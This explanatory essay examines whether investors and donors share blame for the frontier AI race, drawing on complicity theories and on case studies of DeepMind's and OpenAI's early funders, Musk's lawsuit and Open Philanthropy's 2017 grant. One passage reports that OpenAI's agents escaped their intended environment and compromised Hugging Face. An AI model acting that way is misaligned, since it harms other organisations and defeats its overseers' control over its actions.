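# The moral responsibility of investors and philanthropic funders in the race to build advanced AI

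## Who pays for frontier AI, and when a funder shares blame

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Building these models costs billions of dollars a year, and the labs needed outside funding long before they had customers. Some of the first funders were donors and investors who feared advanced AI and hoped that a careful organisation would build it more safely than others would. Venture capital firms and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon later invested far more, and the public has been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market since November 2026.

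The moral question arises because the labs are in a capabilities race, in which each builds or releases stronger models sooner because its rivals do. Some of the people building these models think this is reckless. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. If they are right, the people who funded the race may be guilty of complicity, a blameworthy contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. How guilty they are depends partly on the facts about each funder and partly on what complicity requires, which philosophers dispute.

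### How money becomes capability

Most of a lab's money goes on computing power, or "compute". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, leaving a gap of about $5 billion that customers did not cover. About $4.1 billion went on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute to run the models for customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures are rough because they rest on press reports of the company's own late-2025 projections. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.

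Capital also gives a lab time. A lab that loses money must raise more before its cash runs out, and a large round lets it try ideas that may fail. It must also commit large sums in advance, because labs often buy server capacity before they know how many customers will want it, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Investors carry the risk that a lab will buy too much and ruin its margins, or buy too little and lose customers to a rival.

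The money probably also changes where the world's chips go. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that much of the world's AI compute lay outside the top labs, and that revenue and funding had let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world total grew. For now, extra funding can therefore shift existing capacity to the frontier labs. This shift will get harder once the top labs hold most of that capacity, because their growth will then depend on how fast factories and data centres can expand.

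One lab's progress can speed up another's in at least two ways. First, it can show what works. A company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and, as Epoch AI explains, has to spend heavily on experiments to find the good ones. A follower that can see the results can presumably skip some of the failures. Second, it can make other labs afraid of falling behind. Lab leaders said publicly in September 2026 that they could not safely slow down alone, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A funder who pays for one lab's next model may therefore also speed up labs it has never funded.

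### Four kinds of funder

Funders differ in what they hand over, what they get back and how much say they have.

| Funder | Gives | Receives | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | A gift or grant, usually to a non-profit | No ownership; perhaps a promise about how the lab will use the money | Conditions on the grant, occasionally a board seat |
| Early equity investor | Cash for new shares in a private company | A share of the company's future value | Negotiated rights, access to information, the power to refuse more money |
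| Strategic partner | Cash, often together with computing power | Shares, plus income from selling the lab computing power or selling its models | Contract terms and the lab's dependence on its supply |
| Holder of listed shares | Usually cash to the previous owner of the shares | A share of the company's value, easy to sell | A vote, if the shares carry one, and the option to sell |

A safety-motivated funder is one who pays at least partly to make advanced AI less dangerous. Such a funder can fall in any of these rows, because the term describes the motive for the funding, not its effects.

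The last row depends on the distinction between primary and secondary markets. In the primary market, a company sells new shares and keeps the cash. In the secondary market, one holder sells existing shares to another, and the company receives nothing. *Criminal Investors* (Jennings 2025), a legal study of people who invest in law-breaking firms, stresses that only primary buyers fund a company directly. Jennings also mentions two arguments for holding secondary buyers responsible. They hold up the share price, which may encourage managers to go on as they are, and early investors pay in because they expect to sell to somebody later. Jennings considers both arguments too aggressive for a criminal court. The second has some moral force, since a venture firm's whole plan depends on eventually selling its shares.

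Jennings also separates three things that investment can do for a wrongdoing firm: cover its starting costs, pay for its growth, and change the incentives of the people inside it. The example is Done Global, a telemedicine start-up whose founder federal prosecutors accused in 2024 of illegally distributing forty million pills of Adderall and other stimulants. Without venture money, the company might never have opened, might have sold far fewer pills, or might have stayed small and within the law because it wasn't under pressure to grow quickly. Training AI models is legal, so the comparison extends only to cause and effect, but investment can affect an AI lab in the same three ways. Early funding may determine whether the lab exists, later funding may determine how fast it moves, and the terms of either may push it to hurry.

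### Causing a harm and being to blame for it

Two investors can make the same investment in the same company, with the same result, while one knows that the company will break the law and the other has no idea. As Jennings points out, only their states of mind differ. So proof that a funder's money sped up the race would not be enough to show that the funder deserves blame.

A funder who did nothing wrong can still have duties now, because blame concerns only what someone did with the knowledge and choices they had at the time. An investor who reasonably thought a small lab harmless may today own a valuable stake and be able to influence the founders. Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* discusses a proposal by the political theorist Avia Pasternak that someone who innocently profits from an injustice should give up the gain, while someone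 who knew of the benefit or sought it out may owe the victims more. If the race is a wrong, early shareholders could owe something simply because they benefited from it.

### Two accounts of complicity

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, starts from cases in which no individual's contribution makes a difference. About a thousand Allied aircraft firebombed Dresden in 1945. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog account of a talk by Kutz, notes that just as many people would have died if any one plane had stayed home, so every crew member could say that his part made no difference. On the common-sense view, people are accountable only for harms that they made a difference to and had control over, so almost no one would be accountable for the bombing.

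Kutz rejects both standards. His Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) sets out in full, holds that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz's *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (2010) summarizes the idea as "Participation means implication." People are tied to the result by a participatory intention, which is the intention to do one's part in something a group is doing together. For example, if I buy the wine and you buy the cheese for our picnic, each of us intends to do our part in having the picnic together.

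Funders often describe their part narrowly, as Miriam does in a case Kutz discusses. She is a pacifist whose research in a university lab is paid for by the Defense Department, and the military will probably use the technology in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project. A donor who claims to have paid only for an AI lab's safety research could expect a similar reply, at least where that research helps the lab sell its models. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, because some people are comfortable with a flattering account of their own role. She would instead check whether the account is coherent, given what the institution is set up to do. That seems the better test for funders, because outsiders mostly can't know their private thoughts.

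Lawford-Smith raises a different problem, which is that the principle covers what "we" do, and a shopper who buys a T-shirt shares no project with the factory that exploits its workers. Investors are much more closely involved with a company than shoppers are, though philosophers disagree about whether merely holding its shares counts as taking part in what it does. The principle is even harder to apply to the race, because rival labs want each other to lose, which makes it odd to call their rivalry a joint project. Kutz's principle most plausibly implicates a funder in what the lab it funds does, including a decision to race, but not in what competitors do in response. We need an account based on causation to judge a funder's responsibility for those responses.

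In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) imagines a villain who asks criminals for donations to hire an assassin. Hundreds of small gifts arrive, totalling far more than the job costs, so no single gift was needed. Bazargan-Forward argues that every donor is still liable for the murder, because giving to a fund with a declared purpose amounts to accepting a promise, and the villain then acts as the donors' agent. This relationship is stronger when the stakes are higher or the agreement is more formal, and it covers only what the agent foreseeably does in pursuit of the agreed end. The argument helps in judging donors to labs that raised money on a mission. A donor who gave money for careful research has a grievance against a lab that used it to race, but the grievance is a much weaker defence if the race was easy to foresee.

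The rival account, set out in *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), keeps causation central. It defines complicity as a secondary causal contribution, actual or potential, to somebody else's wrong. People who plan and carry out the wrong together are co-principals, which is worse than being complicit, and each bears full responsibility. A strategic partner that helps decide when a lab launches its products might be a co-principal.

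Blame comes in degrees. In Lawford-Smith's summary, it depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor was, how much the act contributed, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Contributors are responsible only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, that the act would contribute and that what it contributed to was wrong. Contribution has six measures: how central the act was (its size and its chance of being essential), how close it came to the wrong, whether anyone could reverse it, whether it was part of a repeated pattern, whether the contributor helped to make the plan, and whether the two parties adjusted to each other. Lepora and Goodin suggest a weighted average between 0 and 100. That number would look more exact than it is, because choosing the weights is a moral judgement, but critics who use the list must say which part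 of a funder's conduct was bad.

*Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) explains that, under this account, anyone who knowingly makes even a slight contribution owes a moral justification for it. There may be a good one, since an act can be complicit and still be right, all things considered. The best defence for safety-motivated funders is to admit that they helped to build dangerous technology and argue that the alternative, a frontier made up only of less careful companies, was worse.

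### Would someone else have paid?

Funders' most common defence is replaceability, the claim that someone else would have supplied the money. It concerns counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without this funder. The argument is very strong when investors are queuing to fund a popular company, because the next in line replaces anyone who drops out and the lab buys the same chips on the same day. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute, even though the largest labs now plan projects that cost far more than their profits. An ordinary investor in 2026 can fairly cite that conclusion, but the backer of a lab with no product and little investor interest cannot.

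Even where another investor would replace a funder, the new money may come later. If there is an 80 percent chance that another investor pays at once and a 20 percent chance that the lab waits a year, the expected delay is 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 months, which is substantial in a race. The new money may also cost the lab more, leaving it less to spend, or bring less prestige, which matters because a well-known backer reassures later ones. It may also carry different terms, which can count for or against the original funder. A funder who secured real safety commitments may have made the race safer without speeding it up, but the comparison counts against the funder if the replacement would have been more patient.

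The excuse that someone else would have invested also has a logical problem. If each of ten investors could use it by pointing to the other nine, nobody would have financed anything. Katz imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at one man, all hitting him at once, when ten rocks would have killed him. No single throw made a difference, yet it is hard to believe that no thrower helped to kill him. Katz therefore counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of the set of conditions that actually sufficed. By that test, the investor who paid is a cause, unlike a substitute who was only ready to pay. Katz concedes that a person whose contribution would be very small may have only a weak reason not to make it.

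Kutz holds that being replaceable does not excuse a funder, because making no difference to the outcome is not a defence. Lepora and Goodin hold that it reduces the blame without removing it. I think their position fits AI funding better in one respect, because it allows for degrees of blame, and a lab's founding backer has done something more serious than the owner of a single listed share.

### The view that there is nothing to blame

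All of this assumes that someone is doing wrong, and many people deny that. Some think faster AI is simply good. If it brings a cure forward by a year, it saves people who would have died waiting, and whoever paid for the speed deserves thanks. The benefits are no longer hypothetical. Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Others think the catastrophic risk is too small to outweigh gains like these. We let people fund airlines and chemical plants even though both impose some risk on strangers.

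Bessent's argument is different because it can be sound even if the race is dangerous, as long as losing to China would be worse. That makes it a justification for racing, but it doesn't settle how much risk a country should accept to win.

The disagreement depends on how large the risk is and whether haste adds to it. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgement, and nobody has a way to measure the true figure. Alex Bores, a New York legislator critical of the industry, says technology companies have a history of sending one message and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, which is a reason to treat the labs' public alarm with some suspicion. Still, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at top speed for much longer. The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment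 and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. That was not a catastrophe, but it makes it hard to call the risk negligible. Someone who remains unconvinced can still put the questions below to a funder and use the answers to judge how much credit the funder deserves.

### Five questions for every case

1. How much did the money matter? The comparison is with the likely alternative, including its date, price, terms and prestige. The answer weighs heavily for Lepora and Goodin and hardly at all for Kutz.

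2. What did the funder know, or what should it have found out? The relevant moment is the payment. Whether results that nobody could foresee may also count against a funder is the problem of moral luck.

3. What control did it have? Board seats, votes, contracts and the power to withhold the next payment all count, whether or not the funder used them. Jennings treats influence as central, alongside knowledge, because an investor who can push a company towards wrongdoing can usually push it the other way.

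4. What did it aim at? Sharing a wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse. Disliking the wrong does not cancel it, though a funder who paid in order to reduce the danger has a justification to offer that a pure profit-seeker lacks.

5. What did it do afterwards? No one can take back cash that a lab has spent on a training run, but a funder may still have shares, votes and a public voice. Even participants who changed nothing, on Kutz's view, owe regret and some honest self-scrutiny. Whether they can also make up for the harm by doing good elsewhere, which philosophers call moral offsetting, is a harder matter.

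## The first backers of DeepMind and OpenAI, 2010–2018

The defence that someone else would have funded a company is weakest for its first backers, and few investors took general AI seriously in 2010. That year Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London, with no product and a mission to "solve intelligence and use that to solve everything else". Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015, largely in response to that purchase. Elon Musk put money into both DeepMind and OpenAI.

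### DeepMind's investors

DeepMind's largest outside investor was Founders Fund, the venture firm of the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Hassabis has called Thiel the company's first "major" investor. Thiel had never backed a company outside the United States and wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, but the founders persuaded him otherwise. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune helping to build Skype, invested later. He wrote, in a correction to a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, that his fund had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with a stake of about 1 percent.

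The other holdings below come from the UK company register, by way of Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

| Holder at the sale | Share of DeepMind | Value at $600 million | Seat on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 27.4% | $164 million | Luke Nosek, for the fund |
| Demis Hassabis | 20.9% | $126 million | Yes; the founders always held a majority |
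| Elon Musk | 3.1% | $18 million | No |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | about 1% | $6 million | Tallinn himself |

The values are rough because they assume every share sold for the same price and because accounts of the total sale price differ. The usual figure is $600 million, but LittleSis, a database of powerful people, lists the price as "more than $400 million".

Thiel's money probably mattered most. He invested a large sum early, and there is no sign that another large investor was ready to replace him. Without his money, DeepMind might have started later, stayed smaller or moved to California. Tallinn joined after others had invested, and the company could probably have sold his 1 percent stake to someone else.

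A purely commercial investor has a good defence, because they had little reason to foresee where the research would lead. DeepMind had fewer than a hundred people when Google bought it, and most experts in 2010 thought human-level AI was many decades away. Backing a small research company looked no worse than backing any other speculative scientific project.

Tallinn can't use that defence. In March 2009 he had spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of superhuman AI, looking for flaws in his argument and finding none. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that the DeepMind investment first prompted Tallinn's fears, but this conversation came before the investment. Thiel had also heard the argument, as a donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Anyone who accepted the argument had to think that DeepMind would become dangerous if it succeeded.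 Tallinn had a justification for investing despite that danger.

### Buying a voice

First, he wanted some influence inside the companies. In a 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, he said that he had always worried about speeding them up, so he avoided large stakes and bought "just enough to have a voice". He told founders that he was investing his own money and had no boss, so he wouldn't push them to take a defence contract they felt uneasy about, whereas a venture firm must answer to the people whose money it manages.

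His other reason for investing was to "displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. A company sells a limited number of shares in each round, so when a worried investor buys some, fewer are left for indifferent investors.

A worried investor can displace a less worried one only if the round would have filled anyway. Suppose a lab wants $10 million. If it can raise all of it elsewhere, a worried investor's $100,000 adds nothing to its budget and slightly improves the mix of owners. If it can raise only $9.9 million elsewhere, the same $100,000 pays for extra research and displaces nobody. Even a displaced investor still has the cash and may invest it in a rival lab. In Tallinn's case the effect was tiny anyway, because Founders Fund owned about 27 times as much of DeepMind as he did.

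Tallinn had a voice at DeepMind. His board seat gave him a lot of access for 1 percent of the shares, and he and Hassabis became friends. But the founders' majority meant that no investor could overrule them. Their majority also protected them from investors who wanted them to hurry, so Tallinn was less needed as a counterbalance than he might have been elsewhere.

When the founders sold DeepMind to Google, the investors lost their formal power along with their shares. Facebook had also been interested, so opposing the sale might only have changed the buyer. The founders did get Google to agree to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the board's members or decisions, and in January 2017 the Guardian was still asking what had happened to it. Even if Tallinn's influence helped to win that promise, outsiders had no way to check whether Google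 kept it. Meanwhile DeepMind grew to more than 500 people and lost £54.3 million in 2015 alone, which Google could easily afford. An investor who buys shares to gain influence has to plan for the company's eventual sale, and DeepMind's was easy to foresee.

Tallinn concluded in 2023 that "Plan A failed." The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded, had just organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The labs he had funded did not sign. He told Semafor there was a "dissonance" between the labs' private concern and their public avoidance of any step that would address it. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had heard plenty of reasonable talk inside the labs about coordinating and being careful, but nobody ever named a date. Three years later, on the podcast Manifold, he accepted that he could not make a company do something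 it didn't want to do.

His investment was small, late and probably replaceable, so it can't have sped DeepMind up much, and on the causal account of complicity that keeps his share of any blame low. His reputation was harder to replace. He had deliberately used what he called his "brand" to gain access, and a lab may find it easier to recruit people who worry about AI if someone well known for that worry sits on its board. The investment also led to others, including one in Anthropic, whose first funding round he led. The plan's harm was therefore probably modest at DeepMind and larger in what followed, while its benefits are hard to find at either stage.

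### A counterweight to Google

Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return. He was worried by what he saw, and became more worried when Google bought the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed him to say that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In December they and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit, with Altman as co-chair.

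The argument for funding it went roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever any one group decides.
2. On the trends of 2015, that somebody would probably be Google.
3. One company in sole control of such a technology might be careless with it, or use it for its owners at everyone else's expense.
4. A non-profit lab, with no shareholders to satisfy, would be more careful and would share the benefits.
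5. So people who fear advanced AI should pay for such a lab, and pay enough for it to keep up.

The fifth step caused trouble almost at once. OpenAI announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion". OpenAI (2025) told the court in Musk's later lawsuit that it had received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, or 13 percent of the pledge. Musk gave $38 million according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyer's figure, in Fortune (2025), was about $45 million. He therefore supplied somewhere between 29 and 34 percent of the total, more than the $30 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy promised in 2017. (Kahn also counts Tallinn among OpenAI's early backers, but Semafor reports that he offered to support its safety research and in the end gave nothing.)

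The $1 billion pledged to OpenAI may have sped up the race to build advanced AI even though $867 million of it was never paid. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk pressed for the large figure because he thought a smaller one would look hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Researchers choosing an employer and executives at rival labs had to take the pledge seriously, since they couldn't know that most of the money would never arrive.

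But the donations were far too small to fund the lab. They averaged about $27 million a year, roughly a third of DeepMind's loss in 2015. OpenAI says it was clear by 2017 that the lab needed more capital than charity could provide. The next year it decided to create a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested in 2019. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). This claim is the fifth step of the founders' argument, and OpenAI undid the fourth step by acting on it.

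### Whether the second lab made the race

Tallinn said on Manifold that Hassabis planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use the time to make AI safer. To still finish first, it could stop for no longer than its lead, whether that was two years or three months. Tallinn says the plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, and then Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas move between the labs and keep them close together. On this view, OpenAI's donors funded a rival that ended the one arrangement under which a lab might have slowed down.

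OpenAI's defenders have two good replies. The first is that the plan depended on Google, whose executives could overrule Hassabis and whose ethics board gave outsiders little reason to trust the company. The second is that a rival would have appeared anyway, since Facebook had the money and had already tried to buy DeepMind. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a rival that arrived three years later would have given the leader three more years in which it could wait without losing its lead. Nobody knows how many years earlier Google faced a rival because of OpenAI's donors.

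Another problem with the argument itself is that anyone who distrusts the current leader can use it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Musk also fell out with OpenAI, and he founded xAI in 2023. If every group with a grievance against the leading lab is entitled to start another one, the result is the race the first group set out to prevent, even though each group's funders can truthfully say they only wanted a safer alternative.

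Some of this was clear at the time. Less than a week after the launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticised OpenAI's promise of openness in *Should AI Be Open?* He imagined a race between a careful scientist and a careless one. If they start even, the careless one wins because skipping the safety tests saves time. The careful one can win only by being far ahead, which is possible if the best researchers all join her. But if she publishes everything she learns, the careless one can download it and switch on his machine while she is still testing hers. Alexander worried most about AI going very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because nobody would have time to correct a mistake. OpenAI's plan would work better if progress were slow and many labs were watching one another.

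The founders read Alexander's essay. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and the others that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup." OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation said that it would seek to release its technology as open source where applicable, while the 2020 version committed it only to distributing the technology for the public benefit. Becoming less open met part of Alexander's objection, but it also removed much of what had distinguished OpenAI from Google and did nothing about the shrinking lead. So the donors had heard a serious version of the criticism within weeks of the launch, when they had paid only a small part of the money.

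### What Musk's lawsuit revealed

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, the co-founder Greg Brockman and the company. His *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) accused them of collecting donations under "solemn promises" that OpenAI would stay a non-profit for the benefit of humanity. He testified, "It is not okay to steal a charity" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'*, 2026).

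OpenAI replied that the gifts came without conditions. Most of the legal argument was about how Musk had paid. He gave to donor-advised funds and to a Y Combinator charity that collected money for OpenAI before it had its own tax status. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that lets a donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend later where the money should go. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up legal control in exchange for the deduction, and that the intermediaries had attached no restrictions when they passed the money on. In 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, asked why anyone would give tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer answered that his relationship with Altman had been "built on trust".

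The evidence about Musk's own aims was awkward for him. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, through a majority stake in a for-profit company or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and the other founders refused. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge who declined to block OpenAI's conversion in 2025 noted evidence that Musk had considered making it a for-profit company himself. She also called it a "toss-up" whether the donations had created a charitable trust at all. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary. According to OpenAI, Musk responded by asking Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it. Together with the 2015 emails, this evidence suggests that the founders cared at least as much about who reached advanced AI first as about the winner's legal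 form.

The judge nevertheless found enough in Musk's claims to send them to trial. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously that he had sued too late. They found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk has announced an appeal. As his lawyer stresses in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, there is no finding on whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. The court also did not consider whether OpenAI had made AI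 more dangerous, because the judge ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the trial.

### A donor who says he was deceived

If Musk's account is true, the deception may excuse his donations. The court's finding about 2021 is weak evidence of what he knew when he donated, because he made most of his gifts years earlier. The finding is more relevant to his later conduct, since he waited until 2024 to sue.

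If Altman and Brockman misled Musk, they misled him about whether OpenAI would stay a charity and who would profit from it, not about the plan to build advanced AI in competition with Google. He signed up for that plan and co-chaired the lab. A donor deceived about a charity's finances has a claim to get the money back, but no excuse for the competition he openly paid to start. On Bazargan-Forward's view, he is also responsible for whatever the lab foreseeably did in pursuing it.

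The commercial turn was partly foreseeable. In December 2015 a donor could reasonably have believed that OpenAI would receive the billion dollars pledged and could run on donations. By 2017 the founders were discussing how to raise far more than that, and Musk was making proposals of his own. He also had little protection if the other founders broke their word. Since he believed the technology might threaten civilisation, he had a strong reason to put his conditions in writing rather than rely on trust. His best defence is that, as co-chair, he had more direct control than most contracts could have given him, but he gave that up when he resigned.

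His founding of xAI weakens the plea further, though it is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than his opponents suggest. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. A man can run a business and still consistently object when a charity he funded becomes one, just as an art dealer can object when a museum sells its paintings.

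Musk's decision to start xAI undermines the suggestion that he would have behaved differently if he had known the truth. A lie excuses a donor only if honesty would have changed what the donor did. In 2023 Musk signed the letter asking for a pause, and that same year he started a commercial lab to compete with the companies it was addressed to. Asked at the trial whether xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's, he answered "Partly", so OpenAI, which he had helped to fund, was speeding up another lab. He could still defend xAI as a new counterweight, this time to OpenAI. But that defence accepts that joining the race can be right, so he can't rely on it and also say that he was tricked into joining the first time.

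## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

Musk relied on trust, which gave him little protection. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, got a seat on OpenAI's board. It promised the lab $30 million in 2017, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took the seat. Few safety-motivated funders have paid so openly for influence, and people who worry about AI have argued about the grant ever since.

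### What the funder said it was buying

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, published a short notice of the grant. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as "general support", which it could spend on anything, including research to make AI more capable. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and the notice says that the case for the grant "hinges on" it.

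Open Philanthropy also wrote in the notice that general support would probably do good even without the partnership. It can't easily argue now that it saw a richer OpenAI as a harm and accepted it to get the board seat, because in 2017 it apparently thought a richer OpenAI was a good thing.

Open Philanthropy saw some risks. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy had disagreed, since it thought wide distribution might reduce the danger or increase it if labs needed to keep some breakthroughs secret. OpenAI had since become more cautious, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of a clear disagreement, though it said it wouldn't be surprised by new ones.

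Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was honest, and in 2017 the field was so small that a funder would have struggled to find experts with no connection to any lab. But the advisers best placed to tell Karnofsky that the grant was a mistake had already decided that OpenAI was a good place to work. Open Philanthropy could have reduced the problem by giving the final decision to someone outside the household. OpenAI later promoted both Dario and Daniela Amodei to vice-president, so the conflict of interest grew while Karnofsky was on the board.

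### How much of OpenAI the grant paid for

Critics of the grant often cite OpenAI's 2017 cloud computing bill of $7.9 million, reportedly a quarter of its spending. That implies a total of about $32 million. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show $28.7 million, so a $10 million payment covered 35 percent of the year's costs. Spending rose to $51.5 million in 2018, when the same payment would have covered 19 percent.

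According to OpenAI's figures, the $30 million grant was about 23% of the $133 million OpenAI received in donations, and about a third of what donors other than Musk gave.

The payments may also have arrived sooner than planned. OpenAI's Schedule O, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, mentions a $20 million pledge that a donor made in 2017 and paid in 2018. It doesn't name the donor, but the amount equals the last two instalments of the grant. If this was Open Philanthropy's money, it covered 39 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2018.

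At the end of 2017, OpenAI's assets exceeded its debts by only $7.1 million. Without the first $10 million of Open Philanthropy's grant, and with the same spending, it would have been $2.9 million short. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, leaving the lab with "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026).

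Open Philanthropy probably didn't expect its grant to matter as much as it did. When it agreed to the grant, OpenAI was famous for a billion-dollar pledge, and someone on the funder's side recalls that Altman treated the grant as a friendly invitation, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. The money mattered more than Open Philanthropy had reason to think, which increases its causal contribution but is a poor reason to blame it more, unless a large donor should have asked how much of the billion OpenAI had received.

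### What OpenAI might have done without it

OpenAI would have existed without the grant, since it had already been running for more than a year, but people disagree about how much the grant sped up its work. The estimates below are illustrative. They use real spending figures, but the other assumptions are guesses, and the estimates are mainly useful for showing which guesses most affect the result.

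Without the grant, OpenAI might have done less work. It spent $80 million over 2017 and 2018, and two instalments of the grant made up a quarter of that. If progress were proportional to spending, losing a quarter of two years' budget would have delayed it by six months. The delay would probably have been shorter, because a lab short of money cuts its least promising projects first. If those projects were half as productive as the average, the delay would have been three months.

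Research also progresses less steadily than this arithmetic implies. One critic compares it to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw, with a 1 percent chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract large investors. On those numbers, $133 million in donations gives a 74 percent chance of at least one such result, and the $103 million that remains without the grant gives 64 percent. The grant would then probably have made no difference, but there is a small chance that its effect was enormous.

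Another possibility is that, without the grant, OpenAI would have looked for investors sooner. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, and $30 million would cover seven months of spending at the 2018 rate. OpenAI might therefore have turned commercial about seven months earlier, in which case Open Philanthropy slowed the race down. Someone who reviewed the correspondence for Open Philanthropy considers this the most likely alternative.

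The grant's effect on OpenAI's speed depends on whether investors would have been willing to fund the lab without it. When OpenAI opened its for-profit arm to investors, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla made his firm's largest ever initial investment and sent his own backers a letter of apology in which he admitted "how foolhardy this looks" (Fortune, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI would have had less to show investors. Suppose that, compared with taking the grant, an early deal would have put the lab three months ahead and a failed search for investors would have set it back twelve months. The grant then made no difference on average if an early deal was 80 percent likely. At 70 percent, the grant sped OpenAI up by six weeks on average, and at 90 percent it slowed the lab down by six weeks.

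The last possibility is that other donors, who had promised a billion dollars, would have given more. But even Musk, then the biggest backer, gave far less than he had promised, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and the missed target for 2018 suggests that the others weren't eager to make up the difference. If they had replaced half of the grant, the three-month delay would have shrunk to six weeks.

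| Without the grant, OpenAI | Main assumption | Effect of the grant on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| does less work | the lost spending was half as productive as the average | 3 months faster |
| seeks investors sooner | an early deal is 80 percent likely | none on average |
| gets larger gifts from others | other donors replace half the money | 1.5 months faster |

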